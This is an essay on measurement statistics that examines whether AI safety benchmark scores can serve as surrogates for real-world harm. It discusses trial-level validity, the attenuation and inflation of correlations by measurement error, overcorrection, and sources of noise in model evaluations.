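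The two kinds of unit, benchmark prompts and real queries, also differ in vocabulary. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not measure how closely the benchmarks resemble requests from people who intend harm.

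Kaur also argues that a benchmark score alone puts no upper bound on a model's harm rate in deployment. If a model passes all 520 AdvBench prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence, but it could still fail in conversations that the benchmark never samples. Only data on both measures from past releases can show how benchmark scores relate to harm.

Even within a benchmark, it can be unclear whether the unit is the prompt or the reply. In an example from Kaur, Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model had given a reply more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, and did not publish how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. That figure would have been closer to a harm rate, because users receive individual replies.

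### Four claims about a benchmark

People can mean several things when they call a benchmark valid. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, argue that validity belongs to a claim, not a test. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but not that it reasons like a graduate in general.

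Schultzberg separates four claims that a developer might make about a benchmark.

| Level | Claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The grader labels individual replies as people would | Grader labels and human labels on the same replies |
| Cross-system | The benchmark ranks different models as people would | Scores and human preferences for many models |
| Unit | A change to the product affects each user's outcome only through the surrogate | Surrogate and outcome for the same users |
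| Trial | Changes in the score predict changes in the outcome | Both changes for many past versions |

Most benchmark validation concerns the output and cross-system claims. A developer deciding whether to release a new version needs the trial-level claim, because the decision depends on how the change will affect users.

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The experiments measured both precisely, but differences in the rating explained only about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. A surrogate can therefore be measured precisely and still not be useful. The result is weak evidence about other benchmarks, because the rating was not designed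 to predict clicks and the experiments mixed ten kinds of headline change.

### Exchangeability

Schultzberg assumes that past changes and the next one are independent draws from one population of changes, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. The same relationship between score and outcome must hold for all of them, so that developers can apply what they estimate from past changes to the next one. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper and tells developers to define the population before estimating anything. For example, revisions to a customer-support agent's instructions might form one population, and replacements of the underlying model another.

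Releases of general-purpose models fit the exchangeability assumption badly. One may differ from its predecessor mainly in its safety training, and the next may add the ability to browse the web or run programs. Williams and colleagues warn that their results for the GPT-5 series are not evidence of robustness to sudden jumps in what models can do. A developer could restrict the population to small updates within one series. That would make exchangeability more plausible but leave very few releases to learn from.

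Barnett and Thiergart (2024) raised a similar problem in *Declare and Justify*. They wrote that evaluation-based forecasts of dangerous capabilities had no track record yet, and that models might become dangerous before enough generations had passed to build one. Developers have released many more models since then, but exchangeability requires the releases to be comparable.

### How unit-level and trial-level validity come apart

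Schultzberg proves that neither the unit-level claim nor the trial-level claim implies the other, by constructing one case where only the first holds and another where only the second does. Both cases suppose that every user has a surrogate value *S* and an outcome *T*, and that higher outcomes are better. *Z* is 0 for users on the old version and 1 for users on the new one. The terms *ζ* and *ν* are random differences between users, unrelated to each other or to the version.

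In the first case, the new version changes the surrogate, and the outcome depends only on the surrogate:

*S* = *α*ᵢ*Z* + *ζ*

*T* = *b*ᵢ*S* + *ν*

For each change to the product, one coin toss sets *α*ᵢ, the effect on the surrogate, to 1 or 2, and a second sets *β*ᵢ, the effect on the outcome, to +1 or −1. The slope *b*ᵢ is then *β*ᵢ/*α*ᵢ. This gives four equally likely kinds of change.

| Effect on surrogate, *α*ᵢ | Slope, *b*ᵢ | Effect on outcome, *β*ᵢ |
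|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Every change meets all four of Prentice's criteria. The new version affects both measures, the measures are associated, and among users with the same *S*, the outcome does not depend on the version. But the trial-level R-squared is zero. A developer who sees the surrogate rise, whether by 1 or by 2, has an even chance of having made the outcome worse.

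This case depends on the slope changing sign. An analyst with user-level data would notice that users with higher surrogate values do better under half of the changes and worse under the other half. If the slope were always positive, a rise in the surrogate would always improve the outcome in this model, although the size of the improvement could still be unpredictable. The construction proves only that the failure is possible.

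In the second case, the new version affects the two measures separately but equally:

*S* = *α*ᵢ*Z* + *ζ*

*T* = *α*ᵢ*Z* + *ν*

Both effects equal *α*ᵢ in every trial, so the trial-level R-squared is 1. But among users on the same version, *S* and *T* are unrelated, so the individual-level R-squared is 0. Prentice's fourth criterion also fails, because if *α*ᵢ is 2, users with a surrogate value of 1 have an average outcome of 2 on the new version and 0 on the old one.

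The first case shows that even if conversations flagged by a grader are more likely to end in injury, a release with fewer flagged conversations need not cause fewer injuries. Benchmarks cannot satisfy the unit-level claim because prompts are not users, but the second case shows that they could still predict changes in harm perfectly.

### When the outcome is harm

The outcomes in Schultzberg are product metrics, such as engagement or revenue. For the customer-support agent, the metric is the share of requests resolved without a handover to a human or a repeat contact within seven days. These events are common, and companies can record them routinely. Harm is much rarer, so detecting a change in it takes a much larger experiment. An A/B test needs about 9,300 users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the resolution rate from 60% to 62% at the usual 5% significance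 level. Detecting a halving of GPT-5.4's rate of self-harm violations from 3.7 per 100,000 replies would take about 1.3 million graded replies on each version, roughly the number of conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed across all four deployments.

When a benchmark result is inconclusive, Schultzberg sends the change to an A/B test. This is a reasonable fallback if the worst outcome is a fall in revenue, but if a new release might encourage self-harm, the test exposes users to the harm that the benchmark was supposed to prevent.

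For some harms, there is no outcome to measure. If no release has ever helped anyone build a biological weapon, the change in that harm is zero for every release, so the trial-level R-squared is undefined. Barnett and Thiergart describe another argument that evaluators use for such risks. Evaluators give the model a simpler proxy task and reason that a model that fails it could not do the dangerous one. This works only if success at the proxy task is necessary for the harm, so it fails if there is an unexpected route to the harm that doesn't require that success. Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators might be able to justify the assumption for misuse by people, but saw no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own.

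### From a flagged output to an injury

Even when harm is common enough to count, "harm" can refer to several measures, and people often use one in place of another. These measures form a sequence in which each is a surrogate for the next.

| Measure of harm | Who records it | Why it may differ from the next measure |
|---|---|---|
| Output flagged by a grader | Usually a language model | The grader misreads the rules or the reply |
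| Policy violation in live traffic | Reviewers applying the developer's rules | Many violations hurt nobody, and some harmful replies break no rule |
| Reported incident | Users, journalists, police | People report only what they notice, and publicity prompts more reports |
| Injury or loss | Doctors, courts, insurers | |

The harm rates that Williams and colleagues measured are at the lowest level of outcome. Their graders labelled only the final reply in each conversation, and the sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A benchmark that tracked these rates perfectly would be a validated surrogate for flagged replies in that part of ChatGPT's traffic, but its relation to injuries would still be unknown.

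Predictive power falls with each step along such a chain. Suppose that, across releases, each measure explains 80% of the variation in the next, and that the errors at each step are unrelated. Over the four steps from a benchmark to injuries, the benchmark then explains 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the variation in injuries. If the errors are related, the result can be higher or lower. If two consecutive correlations are positive but each has an R-squared below 0.5, the first and third measures can even be negatively correlated.

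In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that the chain begins inside the benchmark. Its designers reduce an abstract idea such as safety to a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a score. Only 79 of the benchmarks (38%) based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Most of the benchmarks (143, or 68%) tested only isolated single exchanges, although real conversations often run for many turns. In 166 (79%), the main or only result was a pass-fail rate, and just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. The reviewers classified the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative. They conclude that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve harm, because hardly anyone has checked such scores against real outcomes.

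A worked example in the review converts a benchmark failure rate into an expected financial loss. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed 0.6% of HarmBench's copyright tests. Yu and colleagues assumed a platform with 3.6 million queries a year, about 1% of which try to trick the model into breaking its rules, which implies about 216 infringing outputs a year. If 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit, the platform can expect 0.4 lawsuits a year, and at an average of $31,591 in damages the expected loss is about $14,000. The estimate is rough, partly because the 1% includes attempts unrelated to copyright. It also assumes that no other factor changes when the failure rate does. If a new release failed half as often but attracted twice as many attempts, its benchmark score would improve but the expected loss would stay the same.

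How often people ask about a subject can matter more than how often the model fails. Yu and colleagues multiplied the failure rates of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku by the share of real queries in each category. The model failed on 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 15.2% of sexual prompts, a sevenfold difference. Sexual queries were also far more common, so by the reviewers' formula the estimated exposure is about 800 times greater: 900 per 100,000 queries against 1.1. (Their published table gives 120 instead of 900, which does not match the formula.)

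Evidence about outcomes in deployment comes mostly from case studies. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) collects 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and concludes that benchmark success was often a weak proxy for human outcomes. In one deployment, a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases in use. Case studies can show that such failures happen, but not how often.

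### Can an imperfect benchmark still rank models?

A defender of benchmarks can reply that a developer needs to know only which of two models is safer, not the harm rate. The usage adjustment above partly supports this reply, because it multiplies every model's failure rate in a category by the same number and so leaves the ranking within that category unchanged. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, point to image recognition, where model rankings tend to carry over from one benchmark to another even when absolute scores do not. They add that any conclusion beyond the benchmark's own task needs further assumptions and evidence for those assumptions. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (2023) argues that a ranking is itself a measurement and needs the same validation as a score. In its example, one language system beat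 another on four of five test sets and lost on the fifth.

Safety benchmarks seem to rank models reliably only when the models are very different. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ran 13 open models on five benchmarks that all draw on AI companies' usage policies, and paired each set of prompts with each scoring method. They left one scoring method out of the rankings because it labelled nearly everything unsafe. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. Between them, one model trained for finance moved across nine places depending on the pairing. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for concrete harms such as fraud, but not for privacy or hate. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports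 the same pattern for six models under 12 versions of a grader's instructions. The top and bottom of the ranking were stable, but models in the middle changed order.

Agreement is weaker when benchmarks cover different risks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four benchmarks for AI systems that carry out tasks, and finds no evidence that the four rankings agree. But with so few models, two benchmarks would need a correlation of at least about 0.7 to pass the statistical test, so the test could have missed moderate agreement.

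These comparisons provide only indirect evidence about harm, because two benchmarks could agree perfectly and both be wrong. They are also most informative about models that differ widely, while a release decision usually involves comparing a model with its immediate predecessor. Those two models may be as close in safety as the ones whose order changed from one benchmark to another.

Even when models are ranked correctly by failure rate, their ranking by total harm can be different. Yu and colleagues estimated how often American teenagers receive poor replies from chatbots about suicide attempts that caused injury. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the reviewers' standard 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the lowest failure rate of the three,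 at 9.7%, but about seven times Claude's estimated burden.

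## Does noise in the estimates raise or lower the apparent correlation?

Noise lowers the apparent correlation between benchmark scores and harm if the errors in the two are unrelated, such as errors from chance in which prompts and conversations the developer sampled. The benchmark then looks less predictive than it is. Noise can raise the correlation only if the errors are more strongly correlated with each other than the true values are, which can happen when much of the error pushes a release's score and its harm rate in the same direction.

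### How errors enter the variances and the covariance

For the change from one release to the next, *α* is again the true change in the benchmark failure rate and *β* the true change in the harm rate. The developer has only estimates of them, *a* and *b*, which contain the errors *u* and *v*:

*a* = *α* + *u*

*b* = *β* + *v*

The algebra is the same if *α* and *β* are levels instead of changes. The covariance of two sums is the total of the covariances between their parts:

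Cov(*a*, *b*) = Cov(*α*, *β*) + Cov(*α*, *v*) + Cov(*u*, *β*) + Cov(*u*, *v*)

The two middle terms are zero if the errors do not depend on the true values, so that a release with a large true change is no more likely than any other to get an estimate that is too high. This leaves:

Cov(*a*, *b*) = Cov(*α*, *β*) + Cov(*u*, *v*)

The variances follow in the same way:

Var(*a*) = Var(*α*) + Var(*u*)

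Var(*b*) = Var(*β*) + Var(*v*)

This decomposition comes from the statistics of meta-analysis. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, credits Cunningham and Kim with deriving it for online experiments in 2022. Errors always increase the two variances, because the variance they add cannot be negative. They can increase the covariance, decrease it or leave it unchanged.

The reliability of an estimate is the share of its observed variance that is real:

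*k*ₛ = Var(*α*)/Var(*a*) for the benchmark

*k*ₕ = Var(*β*)/Var(*b*) for the harm rate

The benchmark failure rates of the five invented releases, A to E, had a variance of 10. If each release answered 400 prompts, sampling error accounts for about 1.8 of that, so the reliability is 8.2/10, or 0.82. The harm rates had a variance of 250, of which about 30 was sampling error, so their reliability is 0.88.

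To get the correlation, we divide the observed covariance by the square root of the product of the observed variances. The true standard deviations are √*k*ₛ and √*k*ₕ times the observed ones, and the standard deviations of the errors are √(1 − *k*ₛ) and √(1 − *k*ₕ) times the observed ones. The result is:

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*k*ₛ*k*ₕ) + *r*(error) × √((1 − *k*ₛ)(1 − *k*ₕ))

Here *r*(true) is the correlation between the true changes and *r*(error) is the correlation between the errors.

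### Unrelated errors

If the errors are unrelated, *r*(error) is zero and only the first term remains:

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*k*ₛ*k*ₕ)

Since neither reliability can exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot be further from zero than the true one. Statisticians call this weakening attenuation. In 1904, Charles Spearman published a correction for it that divides the observed correlation by √(*k*ₛ*k*ₕ). The observed R-squared is the true R-squared multiplied by both reliabilities.

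Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the result by assuming that, of the two true values and the two errors, only the true values are correlated with each other. It adds that "no mere increase in the number of observations can in any way lessen" the gap between the observed and true correlations. Here each observation is a release, so a developer who adds fifty more releases, each measured as badly as the first few, will get a precise estimate of a correlation that is too low. Testing more prompts and grading more conversations for each release helps because it raises the reliabilities.

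Attenuation can hide nearly all of a strong relationship. In simulations of 200 product changes, Schultzberg set the error variance to twice the real variance on both measures, so each had a reliability of one third. A true R-squared of 0.80 then appeared as 0.09 on average, as the formula predicts (0.80/9).

Real outcome data can be noisier than that. Provenzano, of the fashion retailer Zalando, studied 262 past experiments of the kind companies normally search for a fast metric to replace a slow commercial one. The estimated effects on the slow metric had a reliability of 0.104. With unrelated errors, even a perfect surrogate measured without error would have shown an R-squared of only about 0.10 in such data.

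A low correlation between precise estimates is much stronger evidence of a weak relationship than one between noisy estimates. In Schultzberg's study of Upworthy headlines, the reliabilities were 0.93 for the language model's rating and 0.74 for clicks, so noise could have lowered R-squared by only about a third. After correcting for this noise, the rating explained an estimated 2% or so of the variation in clicks.

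All of this holds on average over many releases. In a short series, the errors may correlate with each other or with the true values by chance. Nimon, Zientek and Henson (2012), in *The assumption of a reliable instrument and other pitfalls to avoid*, cite simulations in which these chance correlations had a standard deviation of about 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the sample size. For ten releases that is 0.33. If the true correlation is 0.3 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.15, but with ten releases and normally distributed values, the observed correlation will exceed 0.3 about a third of the time.

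In this example, noise makes a high correlation less likely. If the developer could measure both changes exactly, ten releases would give a correlation above 0.6 about 16% of the time. With reliabilities of 0.5, that falls to about 8%. A high correlation from a few noisily measured releases may well be a fluke, but the risk comes from the small number of releases, and independent noise in the estimates reduces it.

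### Related errors

The effect of related errors is easiest to see when both measures have the same reliability, *k*. The formula then becomes a weighted average of the two correlations:

*r*(observed) = *k* × *r*(true) + (1 − *k*) × *r*(error)

As the estimates get noisier, the observed correlation moves closer to the correlation between their errors. The table shows the observed correlation when the true correlation is 0.3.

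| Reliability of both measures | Errors unrelated | Error correlation 0.3 | Error correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

In the middle row, the true R-squared of 0.09 appears as 0.02 if the errors are uncorrelated and as 0.30 if their correlation is 0.8. A developer could publish either figure from estimates with the same standard errors.

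When the reliabilities differ, inflation still requires the errors to be more strongly correlated than the true values. The proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which holds for any four numbers:

(*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂)² ≤ (*x*₁² + *x*₂²)(*y*₁² + *y*₂²)

Let *x*₁ = √*k*ₛ, *x*₂ = √(1 − *k*ₛ), *y*₁ = √*k*ₕ and *y*₂ = √(1 − *k*ₕ). Both brackets on the right are then equal to 1, so:

√(*k*ₛ*k*ₕ) + √((1 − *k*ₛ)(1 − *k*ₕ)) ≤ 1

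The left side is the sum of the two weights in the formula for the observed correlation. If *r*(true) is zero or positive and *r*(error) is no larger than *r*(true), replacing *r*(error) with *r*(true) in the formula cannot lower the result. The observed correlation is therefore at most *r*(true) times the sum of the weights. Because that sum is at most 1, the observed correlation is at most *r*(true). Noise can therefore inflate a zero or positive true correlation only if *r*(error) is greater than *r*(true).

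With equal reliabilities below 1, any error correlation above the true one is enough. With unequal reliabilities the weights add up to less than 1, and the error correlation must exceed a higher threshold:

*r*(error) > *r*(true) × (1 − √(*k*ₛ*k*ₕ)) / √((1 − *k*ₛ)(1 − *k*ₕ))

Suppose a benchmark with thousands of prompts has a reliability of 0.95, and a harm rate based on a handful of incidents has a reliability of 0.2. If the true correlation is 0.3, the errors in the two measures would need a correlation above 0.85 to push the observed correlation above the true one. If the true correlation is above about 0.35, even perfectly correlated errors could not do this. A benchmark measured without error has no error to correlate with the harm rate's, so no amount of noise in the harm rate can inflate the correlation.

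Noise is most likely to raise the apparent correlation for the worst benchmarks. If a benchmark has no true relationship with harm, any positive correlation between the errors will make it look predictive. If both reliabilities and the error correlation are 0.5, a useless benchmark would show a correlation of 0.25 with harm, while a very good one, with a true correlation of 0.9, would show 0.70. The noise therefore halves the gap between the two benchmarks, from 0.9 to 0.45.

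Errors can also reverse the sign of a relationship. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give the example of a website where people who click more also buy more, but changes that make headlines more like clickbait raise clicks and reduce purchases. The true effects on clicks and purchases are then negatively correlated across experiments, while the errors in the estimates are positively correlated. If the true correlation is −0.3, the error correlation 0.8 and both reliabilities 0.5, the observed correlation is +0.25. An analyst who looked only at R-squared would conclude that the surrogate was weak but positively correlated with the outcome. In general, errors can inflate R-squared only if their correlation is larger in absolute value than the true correlation.

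The proof assumes that errors are unrelated to the true values. In an example from Nimon and colleagues, the true correlation and the error correlation are both 0.50 and both reliabilities are 0.80, so the formula above gives an observed correlation of 0.50. If the errors in each measure also have a correlation of 0.10 with the true values of the other, each of these two correlations adds 0.04, and the observed correlation rises to 0.58. Correlations between errors and true values would average zero over many samples if the errors are pure chance, but they could persist if, for example, a grader became stricter with releases that really were more harmful.

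### The placebo demonstration

Errors in the estimates can make two effects look correlated when neither exists. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to show this with a company's own records. The report draws on a workshop of 26 experts on online experiments, most of them from technology companies, who wanted to know when a short experiment can predict a long-run effect.

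Suppose a video site has run several hundred experiments, each comparing an old version of the site with a new one, and has recorded how many minutes each user watched in the first week and over six months. An analyst takes the records of one experiment, ignores which version each user saw, and randomly relabels half of the users "old" and half "new". Because the labels are random, the true effect of "new" on both measures is zero. The analyst calculates the difference between the two groups on each measure, repeats the relabeling and calculation for every experiment, and plots the six-month differences against the first-week differences.

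The points fall along a rising line. In some of the relabelled experiments, the "new" group happens to contain more heavy video viewers, who watched more both in the first week and over six months, so both differences are positive. In others, the "old" group contains more of them, and both differences are negative. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a plain regression of long-run effects on short-run effects is biased when the true effects are small, because the measurement errors are correlated.

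The errors in the two estimated effects are exactly as correlated as the two measures are across users, whatever the size of the experiment. If an experiment divides *n* users equally between two groups, the variance of the error in each estimated effect is 4/*n* times the variance of that measure across users, and the covariance of the two errors is 4/*n* times the covariance of the two measures. The factor 4/*n* cancels in the correlation. If first-week and six-month viewing have a correlation of 0.7 across users, the false relationship in the placebo experiments will have an expected correlation of about 0.7 and an R-squared of about 0.49. The small centres of the eye trial had the same problem.

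In real experiments, increasing the size makes the errors contribute less to the apparent correlation. The errors remain just as correlated, but real effects make up more of the observed variance. Larger experiments do not remove the false relationship from placebo data, because reliability there is zero at any size.

Bibaut and colleagues found this pattern at Netflix. They took 96 comparisons from past experiments, with one short-term and one long-term metric that were highly correlated across users. They reduced each experiment to random samples of 15 million and one million users, and fitted a line to the estimated effects at each sample size. The line was about 50% steeper with one million users than with 15 million.

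Unrelated errors would have had the opposite effect. The slope of such a line is the observed covariance divided by the observed variance of the surrogate, which makes it another weighted average:

slope(observed) = *k*ₛ × slope(true) + (1 − *k*ₛ) × slope(error)

In this formula, slope(error) is Cov(*u*, *v*)/Var(*u*), the slope of a line fitted to the errors alone. Smaller samples reduce *k*ₛ. If the errors are unrelated, slope(error) is zero and the line fitted to the estimates becomes flatter as the samples shrink. At Netflix that line became steeper, so the errors must have been related, and slope(error) must have been steeper than the true slope.

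Provenzano measured how much shared error can make a surrogate look better than it is when people use it to make decisions. The test ranked candidate metrics on one set of experiments, then scored the decisions they led to in other experiments by the effect on the slow metric. The ordinary uncorrected ranking scored 0.249 when the decisions and their scores were based on different customers, but 0.562 when both were based on the same customers, because a version that did well by chance on the fast metric tended to do well by chance on the slow one too.

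The same study contains an argument in favour of shared error. Provenzano measured how well 69 candidate metrics agreed with the slow metric, estimating the effects on the candidate from one half of the customers and the effects on the slow metric from the other half so that the estimates shared no error. The candidates whose errors were most strongly correlated with the slow metric's also tended to agree best with it on this measure (a rank correlation of 0.65). In that archive, shared error made the candidates look better than they were but often favoured the right ones. This pattern may not hold elsewhere, and in the clickbait example shared error would favour the wrong metric. The pattern also doesn't help someone who has one benchmark and wants to know how well it predicts harm.

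Benchmark scores and harm rates usually avoid this problem because one comes from test prompts and the other from real users, so their sampling errors are unrelated. Schultzberg notes that separate samples make related errors less likely but do not rule them out, since something else, such as a common grader, may affect both measures. A developer who calculates the benchmark score from the same live conversations as the harm rate has the same problem as the video site.

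### Overcorrection

Shared error can do damage even when it is too weak to inflate the observed correlation. An analyst who knows that noise attenuates correlations will want to undo the attenuation, and Spearman's correction does this by dividing by √(*k*ₛ*k*ₕ), or by *k*ₛ*k*ₕ for R-squared. But the observed correlation may already contain a contribution from shared error, and the division enlarges that contribution too:

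*r*(corrected) = *r*(true) + *r*(error) × √((1 − *k*ₛ)(1 − *k*ₕ)/(*k*ₛ*k*ₕ))

When the errors are positively correlated, the second term is positive, so the same data can give a raw correlation that is too low and a corrected correlation that is too high.

Schultzberg illustrates this with a customer-support agent. The benchmark measures whether sampled replies resolve a request correctly, and the outcome is the resolution rate among real users. Across past changes to the agent, the true effects on the benchmark have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and the estimates have a standard error of 1 point, so the reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. For the resolution rate, the standard deviation and standard error are both 0.3 points, so the reliability is 0.5. The true effects on the two measures have an R-squared of 0.60, or a correlation of 0.775.

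With unrelated errors, the observed R-squared is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.60, or 0.24. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.775 × √0.4 + 0.3 × √0.1, or 0.585, and the observed R-squared is 0.34. The third column of the table shows each observed R-squared divided by 0.4, the product of the reliabilities. The last column gives Schultzberg's averages from 2,000 simulated records of 200 changes each.

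| Error correlation | Raw R-squared | Corrected R-squared, by formula | Corrected R-squared, average in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

The raw figure is too low in every row, and would stay too low until the error correlation passed 0.90. The correction is right only in the first row, and in the last row it gives an impossible R-squared above 1. Schultzberg's procedure replaces impossible results with 1, which is why the simulated average is 0.98 and not 1.05. An analyst who saw 0.98 might reasonably believe that the benchmark could replace the outcome almost perfectly.

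Schultzberg also simulated a company acting on these figures under a rule meant to keep harmful or useless changes below 10% of those released without an A/B test. When the errors were unrelated, the company released 15% of all changes without a test, and 5% of those failed to improve the outcome. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it released 31% without a test, and 12% of those failed to improve the outcome.

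An analyst who gets a corrected correlation above 1 can at least tell that something is wrong. Nimon and colleagues found one in the average reading and writing scores of 13 American states on the SAT, a university entrance test. They treated each state's long-run average as its true score and the difference between that and its 2011 average as error. The observed correlation was 0.90 and the correlation between true scores was 0.91, but with reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.65, Spearman's correction gave 1.33. Most of the discrepancy arose because the errors were correlated with the true scores, and a smaller part because they were correlated with each other. Some of the "error" may be real change in a state's results from year to year, but an analyst correcting the 2011 scores would have made the same mistake. Analysts often cut such a result back to 1.00, which here would have been further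 from the true value than the uncorrected 0.90.

Nimon (2013), in *Convergent Validity of Variables Residualized by a Single Covariate*, found a similar problem in simulations of variables with correlated errors. The simulations compared uncorrected estimates, estimates corrected for unreliability alone, and estimates corrected for both unreliability and the correlation between errors. Correcting for unreliability alone did worst. It did not reliably produce an estimate even when the errors were only slightly correlated, and under some conditions it gave values above 1. The uncorrected estimates did well by comparison. That result depends on the conditions Nimon chose. In the support-agent example with an error correlation of 0.3, the corrected R-squared of 0.85 and the raw 0.34 are about equally far from 0.60.

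The overcorrection may also produce a plausible number, in which case an analyst cannot detect it from the number alone. Suppose an analyst observes an R-squared of 0.24 and knows that the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. The true R-squared is 0.60 if the errors are uncorrelated, 0.39 if their correlation is 0.3, 0.28 if it is 0.5 and 0.14 if it is 0.8. The analyst cannot choose between these values using the two measures' standard errors alone, because those give the size of the errors but not their correlation.

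Better measurement narrows the range of true R-squared values consistent with the observed one. For the five invented releases, with reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.88, the observed R-squared was 0.64. If those reliabilities covered every source of error, the true R-squared would be 0.89 with uncorrelated errors and 0.65 with an error correlation of 0.8.

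## Where do noise and shared errors come from in benchmark scores and harm rates?

Benchmark scores vary with the prompts in the test, randomness in the model's output, and the equipment and grader the developer uses. Harm rates vary because the counts are small and users' requests change over time. Most of these errors affect only one of the two measures, so on average they weaken the observed correlation. Shared errors arise mainly when the developer uses one grader for both measures and its accuracy differs between releases, or calculates both figures from the same conversations.

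### The choice of prompts and the randomness of replies

If a release fails 5% of 400 prompts, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or 1.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 2.8% to 7.2%. If the next release failed 3% of another 400 prompts, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this formula and several refinements at a time when most published scores had no error bars. Miller treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger population and divides the variance of the score into two parts:

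variance of score = (variance between prompts + average variance between replies to one prompt) / *n*

Suppose 20 of the 400 prompts always cause a failure and the other 380 never do. Every run of the test gives exactly 5%, and all the uncertainty comes from which prompts the developer chose. Suppose instead that 40 prompts cause a failure half the time and the rest never do. The expected score is still 5% and the total standard error is still 1.1 points, but repeated runs on the same prompts vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A developer can average out this variation by collecting several replies to each prompt, but needs more prompts to reduce the error from the choice of prompts.

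The choice of prompts matters less when the developer compares two releases on the same ones, because an unusually hard set raises both failure rates. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models this way and found that randomness in the replies usually added more error to the measured difference than the choice of questions did. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the choice of questions typically added less than half as much error as the replies. Wang's data all come from tests of whether answers are correct, so the relative size of the two errors may differ for safety benchmarks.

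Models' replies to harmful requests vary between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 such requests to four small open models and had a grader label each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, 5% to 12% of requests still got different labels across five runs, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, which allows much more randomness, 13% to 24% did. Some of these changes came from the grader rather than the model. The overall failure rate varies less than the individual labels because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Stability also depended heavily on the subject, with labels changing for 89% of the requests for copyrighted material and none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

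The standard-error formula assumes that prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain related groups, such as several questions about one passage. On three tests of Anthropic's models, Miller found that standard errors accounting for this grouping were between 1.1 and 3.05 times as large as the simple ones. A safety benchmark can have the same problem. If a developer rewords 50 harmful requests in eight ways each and the model treats all eight versions alike, the 400 prompts provide only as much information as 50, and the standard error for a 5% failure rate is 3.1 percentage points.

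### Equipment, missing tasks and graders

Tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have further sources of noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, repeating each configuration ten times. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst runs of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale over five runs of a coding benchmark. Most of that variation came from tasks that the agent completed in some runs but not others.

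An agent's score also depends on the computing resources it is given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings ranging from strict limits to none. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, since infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks. The model could also use methods that needed more memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

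Adding tasks would not reduce an error of this kind. If a developer uses the same equipment for every release, most of the error cancels in comparisons between releases. Some may remain, because the size of the effect varied between Claude models. If the developer changes the equipment, the measured change includes the whole effect.

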